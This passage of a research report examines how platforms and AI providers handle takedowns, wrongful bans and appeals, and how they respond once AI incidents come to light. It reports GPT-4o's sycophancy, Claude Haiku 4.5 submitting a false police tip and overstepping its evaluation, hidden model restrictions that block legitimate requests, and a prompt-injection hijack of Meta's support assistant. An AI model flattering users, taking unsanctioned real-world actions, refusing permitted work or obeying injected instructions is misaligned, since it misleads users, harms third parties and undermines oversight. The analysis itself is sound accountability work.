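It is harder to say which feature of the form mattered. Li, the lead researcher, credits the law, and *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the conclusion as "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." That is plausible, but the reports also differed in other ways. The copyright notices were much longer and linked to an original picture that a reviewer could check. The nudity reports offered only the reporter's word that the images were non-consensual, and the posts were tagged as pornography on a site that allows consensual pornography.

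X's nudity form also required an official identity document, which the copyright form did not. Li and colleagues don't explain how invented women met this requirement. If X ignores every report without a valid document, a real victim with a passport might have had more success. But X never told the reporters that anything was missing, although it did ask for more information when a copyright notice was too short.

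The 2024 result may also no longer describe X. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the 48-hour removal rule in the Take It Down Act, so a federal law now covers X's handling of nudity reports too. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test since then, but the 2024 result is a useful baseline for one.

### Can victims find the form?

Staff at the news site Indicator checked 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 for ways victims could report AI-generated nudes. By the deadline, they had found one on every service except Apple's App Store, which let users report an app for pornography but had no option specific to fake nudes.

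Finding a way to report an image could still take work. On five of the 16 services, including Bluesky, Roblox and Twitch, Indicator found no form that people could use without logging in, although two of the five said they would offer one from 19 May. A victim may well have no account on the service where her picture is. Bluesky put the option for deepfakes inside its "Adult content" menu, and Snapchat's in-app menus had no option for them. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that adverts for paid services can push official forms down search engine results.

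Indicator checked whether platforms offered a way to report content, but it filed no reports, so it did not measure how quickly they responded. X passed because its menu has an option to report content under the Take It Down Act. It would presumably have passed in 2024 too, because it already had a form for reporting non-consensual nudity.

### Timed notices about hate speech

The longest-running outside check on response times covers hate speech, which usually targets groups rather than one identifiable person. In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most reported hate speech within 24 hours, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025). To check, the Commission has expert organisations report real posts that they consider illegal and record how the platforms respond.

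The latest round ran from early November to mid-December 2025, under a revised code that is now part of the Digital Services Act system. The platforms had agreed to take part, so they knew more about the test than X did in 2024, although the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) calls it a "mystery shopping" exercise. Forty-one organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The platforms reviewed 57.7% of the notices within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the reported content.

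The code requires platforms to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours, so they met the target overall. Roughly 1,400 notices took longer, and the headline figures don't show how much longer. A review counts as on time even if the reviewer leaves the post up.

The Commission says these results can't be compared with earlier rounds because it changed the method so much. Electron Libre, a French news site, nevertheless treats the 60.6% as a decline from about 64% in 2022.

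Every platform in the exercise except X classed a significant share of the notices as disputed or as errors. The Commission attributes many of the errors to organisations that used the wrong reporting channel. These organisations monitor hate speech professionally, so frightened victims are likely to make the same mistake.

TikTok's on-time review rate depends on which notices are counted. It received 362 notices, of which 241 were valid. Within 24 hours, it reviewed 88.7% of those sent through a designated channel and 90.1% of those sent through the ordinary one. If these percentages cover only the valid notices, TikTok reviewed about 215 notices in time. That could be as little as 59% of all the notices the organisations sent, depending on how many of the other 121 it also reviewed in time.

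The two channels were equally fast, but TikTok removed 83.8% of the content reported through the designated channel and 67.7% of that reported through the ordinary one. The difference may be because the organisations sent their clearest cases through the designated channel, or because reviewers trusted those notices more.

TikTok's report for the second half of 2025 lists 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech, covering 30,128 separate items, according to Social Media Today. The previous section gave 88.7% as the share of user-flagged content that TikTok reviews within 24 hours. That figure is identical to the one for the organisations' designated channel, so it probably describes expert notices during a test. If so, the share for ordinary users is unknown, and the estimate that 13,000 notices a month wait longer than a day is little more than a guess.

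### Thirteen people who reported

Li also led an interview study with victims of non-consensual intimate imagery. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, spoke to 13 adults in the United States between April and August 2025, usually for well over an hour. A consultant trained in crisis counselling sat in on each interview. The researchers recorded how long it took before each person could stop reporting:

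| Time until the person could stop reporting | People |
|---|---|
| Within a day | 3 |
| Several months to a year | 6 |
| Two to three years | 1 |
| Still reporting when interviewed | 2 |
| No time given | 1 |

The median is about half a year if the two open cases last at least that long. Being able to stop doesn't mean every copy is gone, and some participants avoid looking for new ones. All three people who finished within a day were minors when it happened. Platforms' stricter rules for sexual images of children may have helped, although two other participants who were minors needed months.

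These times probably overstate the typical wait, because the researchers recruited partly through an advocacy organisation and deliberately looked for people who had dealt with several platforms. But the study also leaves out anyone who gave up before reporting. The surveys that Li and colleagues cite measure other things. One found that more than a fifth of adults had experienced this kind of abuse, and another that fewer than 30% of those who went to the police found it helpful. No survey seems to have asked a large sample of victims how long they waited.

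### The work before the clock starts

By the time a platform receives a report, the victim may have done days of work.

Victims have to find the images before they can report them. One participant, whose nude photos came from a Snapchat breach, no longer had copies. To report the photos to Google, they had to search the sites that hosted them and submit screenshots, while worrying that someone might steal the screenshots too. Others searched through dozens of pages of other victims' images to find their own.

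Victims who try to protect themselves can also lose evidence or the ability to report abuse. A young woman whose abuser threatened to post her photos on Reddit and Discord blocked and unblocked him several times, and Reddit then wouldn't let her report him. On Discord, she deleted messages she couldn't bear to see and lost the evidence she needed for a report. When she did report a man there, moderators banned her for "unsafe activity", which locked her out for several days.

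Choosing a category for a report can also be hard when the abuse fits several. Someone stole another participant's erotic photos, set up an Instagram account in their name and used it to solicit sex from their followers. Instagram's menu let the participant choose impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content, but not all three. The participant searched online for the category most likely to work, and feared that choosing different ones in different reports would count against them.

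When a victim files a copyright complaint, X forwards it, including the victim's name and street address, to the account that posted the picture. Victims cannot file one if someone else took the photo.

Platforms could remove some of this work. In late 2026 the European Commission accepted Meta's promise of easily accessible ways to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). If a simpler form lets someone report a picture on the day she finds it instead of two days later, the picture comes down two days sooner, though Meta's median response time would not change.

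### The work after the first report

Several participants had to report the same material repeatedly. The person whose photos came from the Snapchat breach filled in Google's form four to six times, about every two or three days, because the sites kept re-uploading the photos. This went on for between one and two weeks, but Google might have recorded it as a handful of quick responses.

The victim of the impersonation account asked 10 to 15 friends to report it and also reported it daily until Instagram acted. Instagram then disabled the account for three days.

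Content usually stays up while the platform decides. One woman's photo was on Tumblr for two weeks before the company acted, and by then people had copied it to other websites, each with a different removal procedure. Another woman needed lawyers, several lawsuits and almost seven weeks to learn from Instagram who was sending her photos to people she knew. Notice-to-action figures don't include that wait because she was asking for information rather than removal.

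Participants said that platforms responded better to lawyers, but few participants could afford one. Elliston Berry's family similarly got a better response with help from a senator's staff. The quickest response described in the interviews came from a teenage volunteer who moderated a Discord group and expelled an abuser within a few hours of seeing screenshots.

### Comparing tests with testimony

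The X test isolates the company's response because the researchers knew where every post was and when each report went in, and they used the same pictures in both groups. Interviews can't isolate it because some participants were remembering events from more than ten years earlier, and their total times combine platform delays with late discovery, new uploads and periods when they were too exhausted to continue.

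But the test also assumes an unusual victim, who reports each post once and then waits three weeks without following up. The people in the interviews tried other categories, recruited friends and complained daily. A persistent victim might have got her picture off X sooner than the nudity group did, though with far more work. The copyright group's 25 hours understates how long a victim would take, because it leaves out the time she would need to learn that copyright law applies to her picture and to write a valid notice.

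Researchers could make tests more like real cases by counting how many reports a removal takes, as well as how many hours. They could start from a logged-out browser, file the report under a plausible but wrong category, and repost the picture after each removal.

Tests of this kind would be harder to run on a chatbot. A researcher can upload a picture to X at a chosen time, but can't make ChatGPT generate a particular false statement about a particular person. Researchers could instead ask chatbots about volunteers, wait for a serious false statement, report it, and then repeat the question every day in many different wordings. They would measure the time from the report until the statement was absent from a large sample of answers. The volunteers would have to agree to let strangers check the false statements a chatbot generates about them.

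## Appeals, wrongful bans and account recovery

Some harms result from the deployer's own decisions. A platform deletes a lawful photo, or closes the account that a shop owner uses to reach her customers, and she has to persuade the same company that it was wrong. Software makes most of these decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. On Facebook, automation accounted for 81% of the 23.8 million ordinary posts removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). In other cases, a thief takes over an account and the owner needs the deployer's help to recover it.

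Correction times should be easier to measure for wrongful bans than for fake nudes or false accusations, because the deployer's own records show when it closed and reopened an account. But most published figures give only how many people appealed and how often they won.

### Three clocks

An appeal is a notice that the deployer has made a mistake, and three different times can follow from it:

- Decision time runs until the deployer answers the appeal.
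- Access time runs until the person can log in again, or until the post is back online.
- Recovery time runs until the person has back whatever the ban cost them, such as messages, customers or income.

A deployer that wrongly rejects an appeal within a minute has decided quickly, but the person is still locked out, so the case remains Open on the five-level scale from an earlier section. Reopening the account moves the case to Contained. It reaches Repaired only when the deployer has also dealt with the person's losses.

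Even a successful appeal can come too late to restore much of a post's audience. Meta removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude from Facebook, although the picture was blurred in line with Meta's rules. The photographer complained in December 2025 to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews such disputes, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. Since Facebook posts get most of their engagement early, the restored photo probably reached few of the people who would otherwise have seen it.

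### Appeals to the platform itself

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a user can first ask the platform to reconsider, free of charge. The platform has to do so promptly, and it may not leave the decision to automated tools alone. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the results that the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Appeals | Share reversed, fully or partly |
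|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram together | 15.3 million | About 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |

Across all the services that disclosed outcomes, including online shops, platforms reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million appealed decisions.

Reversal rates are hard to interpret. TikTok's could mean that it makes many mistakes or that it is unusually willing to admit them, while YouTube's could mean that it makes few mistakes or is reluctant to admit them. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in the half-year for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which may discourage some people with good cases from complaining. The rate depends on the counting method too. Tumblr approved 42% of the appeals in Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, or 47% excluding duplicates.

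The people who appeal are also very unrepresentative of everyone affected by a platform's decisions. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Half of the 20,000 people it wronged appeal, and so do 1% of the 980,000 people it treated correctly. That makes 10,000 justified appeals and 9,800 unjustified ones. If the reviewers get every appeal right, the platform reverses 51% of them, although 98% of its original decisions were correct. The appeal figures leave out the 10,000 people who were wronged and didn't appeal.

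### The same reversal rate, sixty times the wait

EU law requires platforms to publish the median time they take to decide appeals, but Maynard's comparison covers only volumes and outcomes. Reversal rates are usually quoted without decision times, so readers can't tell from them how long people waited for a correction.

Suppose Platform A and Platform B each receive 1,000 appeals from banned users and reverse 400 of the bans. Platform A decides every appeal in 2 days and Platform B takes 120 days, but both publish the same reversal rate of 40%.

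| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wait for a decision | 2 days | 120 days |
| Days locked out, all 400 people | 800 | 48,000 |
| Loss per person at €40 a day | €80 | €4,800 |

If B had reversed 450 bans, it would have the higher reversal rate and might look like the fairer platform. The example also favors B by assuming that every account is restored on the day of the decision with all its followers and messages.

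A published median can also mislead if it covers the wrong cases. Automattic's *Report Appeals* includes the median time the company took to answer people who challenged its decision on something they had reported. In one half-year, 159 of the 161 submissions were not appeals, so the median mostly measures how quickly staff sorted misfiled forms.

### Independent dispute bodies

A user who can't resolve a dispute with the platform can turn to an out-of-court dispute body. National regulators have certified nine of these, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Using one costs the user little or nothing. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but isn't bound by its decision.

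Appeals Centre Europe handles a case in these steps:

1. It checks that the dispute falls within its remit. Hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright do not.
2. It asks the platform for the disputed content.
3. If the platform sends the content, reviewers judge whether the platform followed its own rules.
4. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, without reviewing the case. (For a harmful post that is still online, it can follow the user's link and review the post anyway.)

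Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre made about 10,300 decisions. They took 65 days on average and ranged from two weeks to three months. The law allows 90 days. These periods exclude any time the user spent on the platform's own appeal process.

The usual figure for how often platforms lose disputes is 52%, from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). It covers the closed cases among just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from the first half of 2025. Later, larger counts give higher rates. One, from the Berlin dispute body User Rights, appears in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, which two of the body's staff co-wrote.

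| Decisions against the platform | Source | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | European Commission | Closed cases on three platforms, first half of 2025 |
| 59% | Appeals Centre Europe | Cases in which it reviewed the content, April 2025 to March 2026 |
| 88% | Appeals Centre Europe | All its decisions in the same year |
| 84.4% | Eder and colleagues | All concluded cases at User Rights, 2025 |
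| 85.5% | Maynard | All decided disputes that the largest platforms reported, second half of 2025 |

Default decisions explain most of the spread. The platform sent nothing in 72% of the Appeals Centre's cases, and the user won all of those. At User Rights, 66% of decisions on restricted content rested on missing information, and nearly all of them went to the user. Maynard's figure probably includes many such wins too. The 59% is the best guide to how often reviewers disagree with a platform after looking at the content. (The Appeals Centre has a 52% of its own, for posts that platforms had removed, but it has nothing to do with the Commission's.)

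The 59% describes a small, selected set of cases. Users took 14,989 disputes to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 appeals that platforms decided. Three campaign groups that look for posts they believe break the rules supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 cases the Appeals Centre reviewed. The centre overturned the platform in 68% of the groups' cases. Complainants also choose which body to use. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, sent the Appeals Centre only two test cases because the centre checks posts against the platform's rules and not against the law.

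### Winning without getting the account back

Platforms often don't restore anything after a decision is overturned, although the Commission described these decisions as "restoring content and accounts". TikTok followed the outcome in about 90% of User Rights cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% of those against Meta. User Rights has an interest in showing that its work matters, but the Meta result does little to show that.

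Similarly, the Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Most of these users got a decision after about two months but still have not regained access.

Banned users fare worst. Since June 2025 people have sent the Appeals Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and over 5,000 were within its remit. By the end of March 2026 it had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, so platforms might win most of these disputes if they took part.

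In most of the other cases the centre closed, the user won by default and so counts towards the 88%. The centre receives messages every week from these users, who are frustrated that nobody reviewed their case.

People can also lose the right to complain while they wait. The Appeals Centre accepts only suspensions from the previous six months, so someone who waits five months for a platform's answer has one month left. In January 2026, the European Parliament written question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked whether the Commission would set minimum standards for bodies like the Appeals Centre, including time limits and rules on how platforms carry out decisions.

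### Stolen accounts and mistaken suspensions

The owner of a stolen account may have no platform decision to appeal. If the thief posts something forbidden, the platform may suspend the account, and the owner has to prove who they are and that someone else broke the rules. Hungary's dispute body rejected such cases because it found they contained no separate decision that a user could challenge. The Appeals Centre also excludes hacked accounts, so few owners can get an outside review.

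Official figures on stolen accounts give the number of complaints but not how long recovery took. New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about hijacked Facebook and Instagram accounts in 2019 and 783 in 2023. In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general wrote to Meta to demand better protection and support for victims. The complaint counts leave out victims who didn't contact an attorney general, so they show the trend better than the scale.

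Account owners who involve the authorities may get a quick response. In the first half of 2025, EU authorities sent Facebook 1,965 orders to act against illegal content, 216 of which concerned account access. Facebook's median time to carry out an order, across all subjects, was 16.2 hours. Requests for information, 121 of which concerned hacked accounts, took a median of 5.2 days.

Meta has also locked people out by mistake. In 2025 many users complained that it had suspended their accounts for offences they hadn't committed, including child sexual exploitation. Meta admitted to a technical error that had suspended Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. In December 2025 it opened a single support hub for Facebook and Instagram.

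The Commission has provisionally found that Meta's process for letting users challenge its decisions breaches the DSA, according to Slaughter and May. The Oversight Board is reviewing how Meta disables accounts, which Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes as a first, but neither step establishes how long a banned user will wait for an answer.

### What AI companies publish about bans

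Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many bans it reverses. The latest figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones come from previous editions of the same page, going back to Anthropic (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Public Data* by No AI Lockout, a campaign site that copies them from Anthropic.

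| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Many of the others may have been spammers with no grounds for appeal, but nobody outside the company can tell how many gave up.

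These figures don't include any times, which also makes the reversal rate hard to interpret. The last column divides reversals by appeals filed, so an appeal pending since January counts the same as one rejected within an hour. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still waiting at the end of June, Anthropic would have reversed 14% of those it had decided, not 10.6%.

On its support page, Anthropic warns that replies to appeals are taking "longer than normal" after a recent launch, and it gives no target response time. Banned users can still log in to export their data, with some restrictions depending on the violation. This helps contain the harm, since a writer who can download her drafts loses less while she waits.

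OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports, but not of bans or appeals. According to an earlier EU report from OpenAI, users can generally appeal if the company closes their account, and a person reviews the appeal. Both companies also fill in the EU's reporting template, which has a field for the median time to decide appeals. The completed templates cover only users in the EU and, in Anthropic's case, only some features of Claude.ai.

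OpenAI admitted on X that a fault had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and said it was restoring access and working through "related subscription and credit issues", according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. It didn't say how many accounts were affected or how long people were locked out. Some users reported that automated replies had rejected their appeals almost at once, which, if true, would have shortened OpenAI's median time to decide appeals without correcting the suspensions.

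In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user named rvarella asked why the company was still denying appeals after the fault. Someone apparently from OpenAI's support staff replied that the fault was fixed and that anyone still locked out should open a support ticket. A company that knows when a fault began and ended could search its records for the accounts it closed in that period, instead of waiting for the owners to write in.

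The losses can go well beyond a subscription. In another thread on the forum, a customer of more than three years describes losing over 30 custom chatbots and 15 agents that they relied on for their daily work when OpenAI closed the account on 9 July 2026. *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* describes an appeal that OpenAI's system rejected automatically, no way to export any data, and a later refusal on the ground that more than 180 days had passed. Nobody has verified either story, but the 180 days after 26 June 2026 don't run out until 23 December.

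## What AI providers did after harms became known

A provider's records show when it closed an account by mistake, but when its model gives dangerous advice or falsely accuses someone of a crime, outsiders have to piece together the dates from company statements, complaints and news stories. Three of these cases have enough known dates to compare stage by stage.

### An over-agreeable ChatGPT

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version tried too hard to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported outright delusions. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

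- Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The launch checks included no test for sycophancy, the usual term for excessive agreement. Other tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI went ahead.
- On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out the update.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching usage and feedback, staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation.
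- On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On 29 April free users had the old model back, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI published its first explanation that night.
- On 2 May OpenAI published the longer account.

The fault lasted about five days. OpenAI took three days to decide that something was wrong, then hours to reduce the fault and about two days to remove it. OpenAI gives no date for the first complaint, so outsiders can't calculate its notice-to-action time.

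Restoring the old model protected people who had not yet received bad advice, but it did not help those who had already acted on it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If one in a million had made a serious decision based on the model's bad advice, that would be about 500 people.

OpenAI's longer account lists six improvements, such as blocking launches over behaviour problems and announcing even subtle updates. All six concern future models, and the account describes no attempt to reach people who had used the faulty one. OpenAI presumably knew which conversations took place on those days and could have attached a notice to them.

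### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its AI models, invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on one of these pages, on the Philadelphia police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

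Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published a report two days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, and stressed that such cases involve real victims and grieving families (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic in fact told the police 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

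Correcting this harm took one message telling the police that the tip was false. Nobody has reported any other damage to undo, so time to remediation was also 81 days.

If time to remediation were measured from when someone notifies the provider, the measurement would never have started in this case. The police had no way to tell that an AI system had sent the tip, or whose system it was, because only Anthropic had the records.

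The harm stayed small because the tip happened to be marked as spam. A detective who had followed it up in July would not have heard from Anthropic until October. Anthropic also disclosed in its report that a model had submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping before submission. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should prevent a repeat.

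### A false story about a private person

ChatGPT had stopped repeating the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen by the time noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. A product update, not his own complaint to OpenAI, appears to have caused the change.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) follows the case through two incident databases and finds neither a decision by the authority nor a fine. Each record is based on a single news article, so a later decision could easily be missing.

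OpenAI said that it could not correct the wrong date of birth in noyb's 2024 complaint, so the time to a full correction for that person has no end date.

### Where the time went

| Stage | GPT-4o update | Philadelphia tip | Holmen's false story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 April 2025 | 18 July 2026 | Before March 2025 |
| Who found it | OpenAI, by 27 April | Anthropic, by 7 October | Holmen |
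| First action | New system prompt, 27 April | Message to the police, 7 October | Template reply to his complaint |
| Correction | Old model back, about 29 April | The same message | Story gone by March 2025, through web search |
| Public disclosure | 29 April and 2 May | 9 October | March 2025, by noyb |
| Left undone | No reported contact with affected users | Nothing reported | Original conversation still stored in March 2025 |
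| Longest delay | Launch to detection, 3 days | Sending the tip to telling the police, 81 days | After his complaint, with no formal correction by March 2025 |

Most of the delay at OpenAI and Anthropic came before they acted, and the corrections were quick. In Holmen's case, the delay came after he complained. The difference is probably due to what each correction required. A rollback changes the model for every user at once, and a message to the police reaches the only people who need it. But nobody can roll back one man's false biography, and filtering his name would only contain the error.

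Three cases are too few to establish a pattern. The dates for the first two also come from the companies, and companies that respond slowly have less reason to publish their dates.

### Faults that few people notice

Providers can date a fault precisely when they choose to. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces a notice from Anthropic about bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse. One affected a small percentage of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and another affected two models from 26 August to 5 September. These bugs did not harm named people, but the first lasted a month, about six times as long as the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's fault was obvious in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Anthropic's affected few requests. Most harms to individuals are more like Anthropic's bug, because only people who know the person would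 notice that a statement about them is false.

Sometimes users can't see what caused a harm. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for hidden limits on how its model Claude Fable 5 helped people who develop advanced language models. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. It kept the limits and warned that its filters might block more legitimate requests while it refined them. People can't give notice of a restriction they don't know about, so making the limits visible still matters for remediation.

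Fixing the system can also leave the person it harmed no better off. Popchanovska and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. He paid full fare. A representative admitted the chatbot had misled him, and the airline said it would update the chatbot but refused the refund. He got about C$812 only after a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay. Measuring time to remediation only up to the chatbot fix would not show when he got his refund.

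### How often anyone puts things right

Few cases have good timelines, and those that do are probably not typical. Larger samples give much less detail about each incident but show how often any correction becomes public.

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of AI incidents and controversies. They worked out ten kinds of response from a sample of 200 incidents. Then they had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read each incident's summary and linked articles and mark which kinds occurred:

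| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| New law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

Xiao and colleagues grouped these responses by purpose. They found that 54% of incidents had some acknowledgement and 15% had any remedy, but the labels "acknowledgement" and "remedy" are both easy to misread.

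Acknowledgement includes public outcry and any statement from those responsible, even a denial. For example, it includes Tesla publishing a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash. The 54% is therefore the share of incidents that drew a public reaction, and the share in which a company admitted harming someone must be lower.

The paper counts penalties and compensation as remedies. A fine counts even though the money usually goes to the government and not to the person harmed. Taking down a fake picture does not count, because the paper's table of responses lists removals under reform. Even if no incident had both a remedy and a removal, only about 26% of incidents would have had either one.

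The 6% of incidents with compensation is probably the most important figure for the people harmed. It includes €3,800 that a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation, and $10.5 million from two background-check companies to customers harmed by inaccurate reports. Each counts as one incident, so the 6% doesn't measure the share of harmed people who got money.

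### Who speaks up

Companies rarely come forward by themselves. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer, in the hope of adding the companies' own disclosures to the news coverage, a practice already used in cybersecurity. They had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read them and found that only five were official statements that a company had made on its own initiative. (The paper once gives the total as 64 instead of 163, but its finding that 97% of the tagged reports fail the definition fits only 163.)

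One of the five statements was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within 24 hours of its launch. Another came from a company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in these about what the companies would do differently. A victim could not have learned from the statements whether or when a correction had happened.

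Most of the other tagged reports quote a company's reply to a journalist or describe what other people did. Twenty-one of them cover fake nudes of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. The pictures dated from the summer of 2023, and the school learned of them that October. Parents, the school, the police and the local council all responded. The database lists no known developer or deployer for the incident, so no provider could be held to a response time.

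Richards and colleagues also tentatively suggest that organisations get better responses than individuals. After the Tay incident, Microsoft published its blog post and promised to improve. When Microsoft harmed an organisation in another incident, it launched an official investigation within a month. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the experience of victims who got an answer only with the help of a lawyer or a senator.

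### Restrictions, money and denial

Popchanovska and colleagues studied more incidents in less depth. They took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and used one news article for each. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to extract the responses described in each article and sort them into 32 types. The model found no response, or no real AI incident, in 2,803 articles. They could classify 6,893 of the remaining entries.

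Courts, police or regulators took action in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Between 20% and 25% involved restrictions on the system or its use, and 13% to 16% involved a financial or market measure. Those responsible denied or avoided responsibility in 3% to 4%.

The financial share is more than twice the 6% that Xiao and colleagues found for compensation, mainly because Popchanovska and colleagues also count steps such as removing an app from a store or halting sales, and leave out incidents with no reported response. They think their figure for denial is too low, because companies that stay silent or stall rarely make the news.

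Restrictions are the nearest thing here to containment. They do not show whether anyone went back to the people already harmed.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, but their filings appear to be a poor source of information on past harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents with 18,229 filings that 328 companies had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after the event. In half of these, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The company itself reported the incident in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%).

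In a January 2026 filing, Meta warned of attacks on AI agents through prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the text a model reads. About eleven weeks later, hackers began using chats with Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to the hackers' own email addresses. They defaced some of the accounts and offered others for sale. Meta reworded the relevant passage in its next filing but added nothing about this type of risk. The new filing also gave owners who had lost accounts in April no information about recovering them.

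This gap is to be expected, because the filings are written for investors and a single stolen account is immaterial to a company of Meta's size. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

Filings now cover more types of risk, and the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in them fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies were mostly adding general warnings after ChatGPT's release, and only 6% of new warnings came within a year after a similar incident at the same company.

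### What the samples can't see

All four studies rely mostly on news reports, which biases their results in two directions. Journalists cover lawsuits and fines more readily than engineering fixes, so a provider that quietly corrects a false statement and apologises to the victim appears in no database. This makes the published shares of harms corrected too low. Companies also have more reason to correct harms when reporters are watching, which makes the shares too high, and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

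An announcement can also be mistaken for a correction. The technology site CNET told staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, after readers found errors in them. In February a news report said that CNET was preparing to start again, but a database entry written in January would show the product as withdrawn.

Language models did most of the coding, and they make mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human coders on 87% of its decisions about responses. Because compensation was rare, even a small error rate could produce a large share of false cases. If the model wrongly marked only 2% of the incidents without compensation, about 20 of the 65 compensation cases would be false. In Popchanovska and colleagues' study, another model rated 87% of the extracted statements as faithful to the article.

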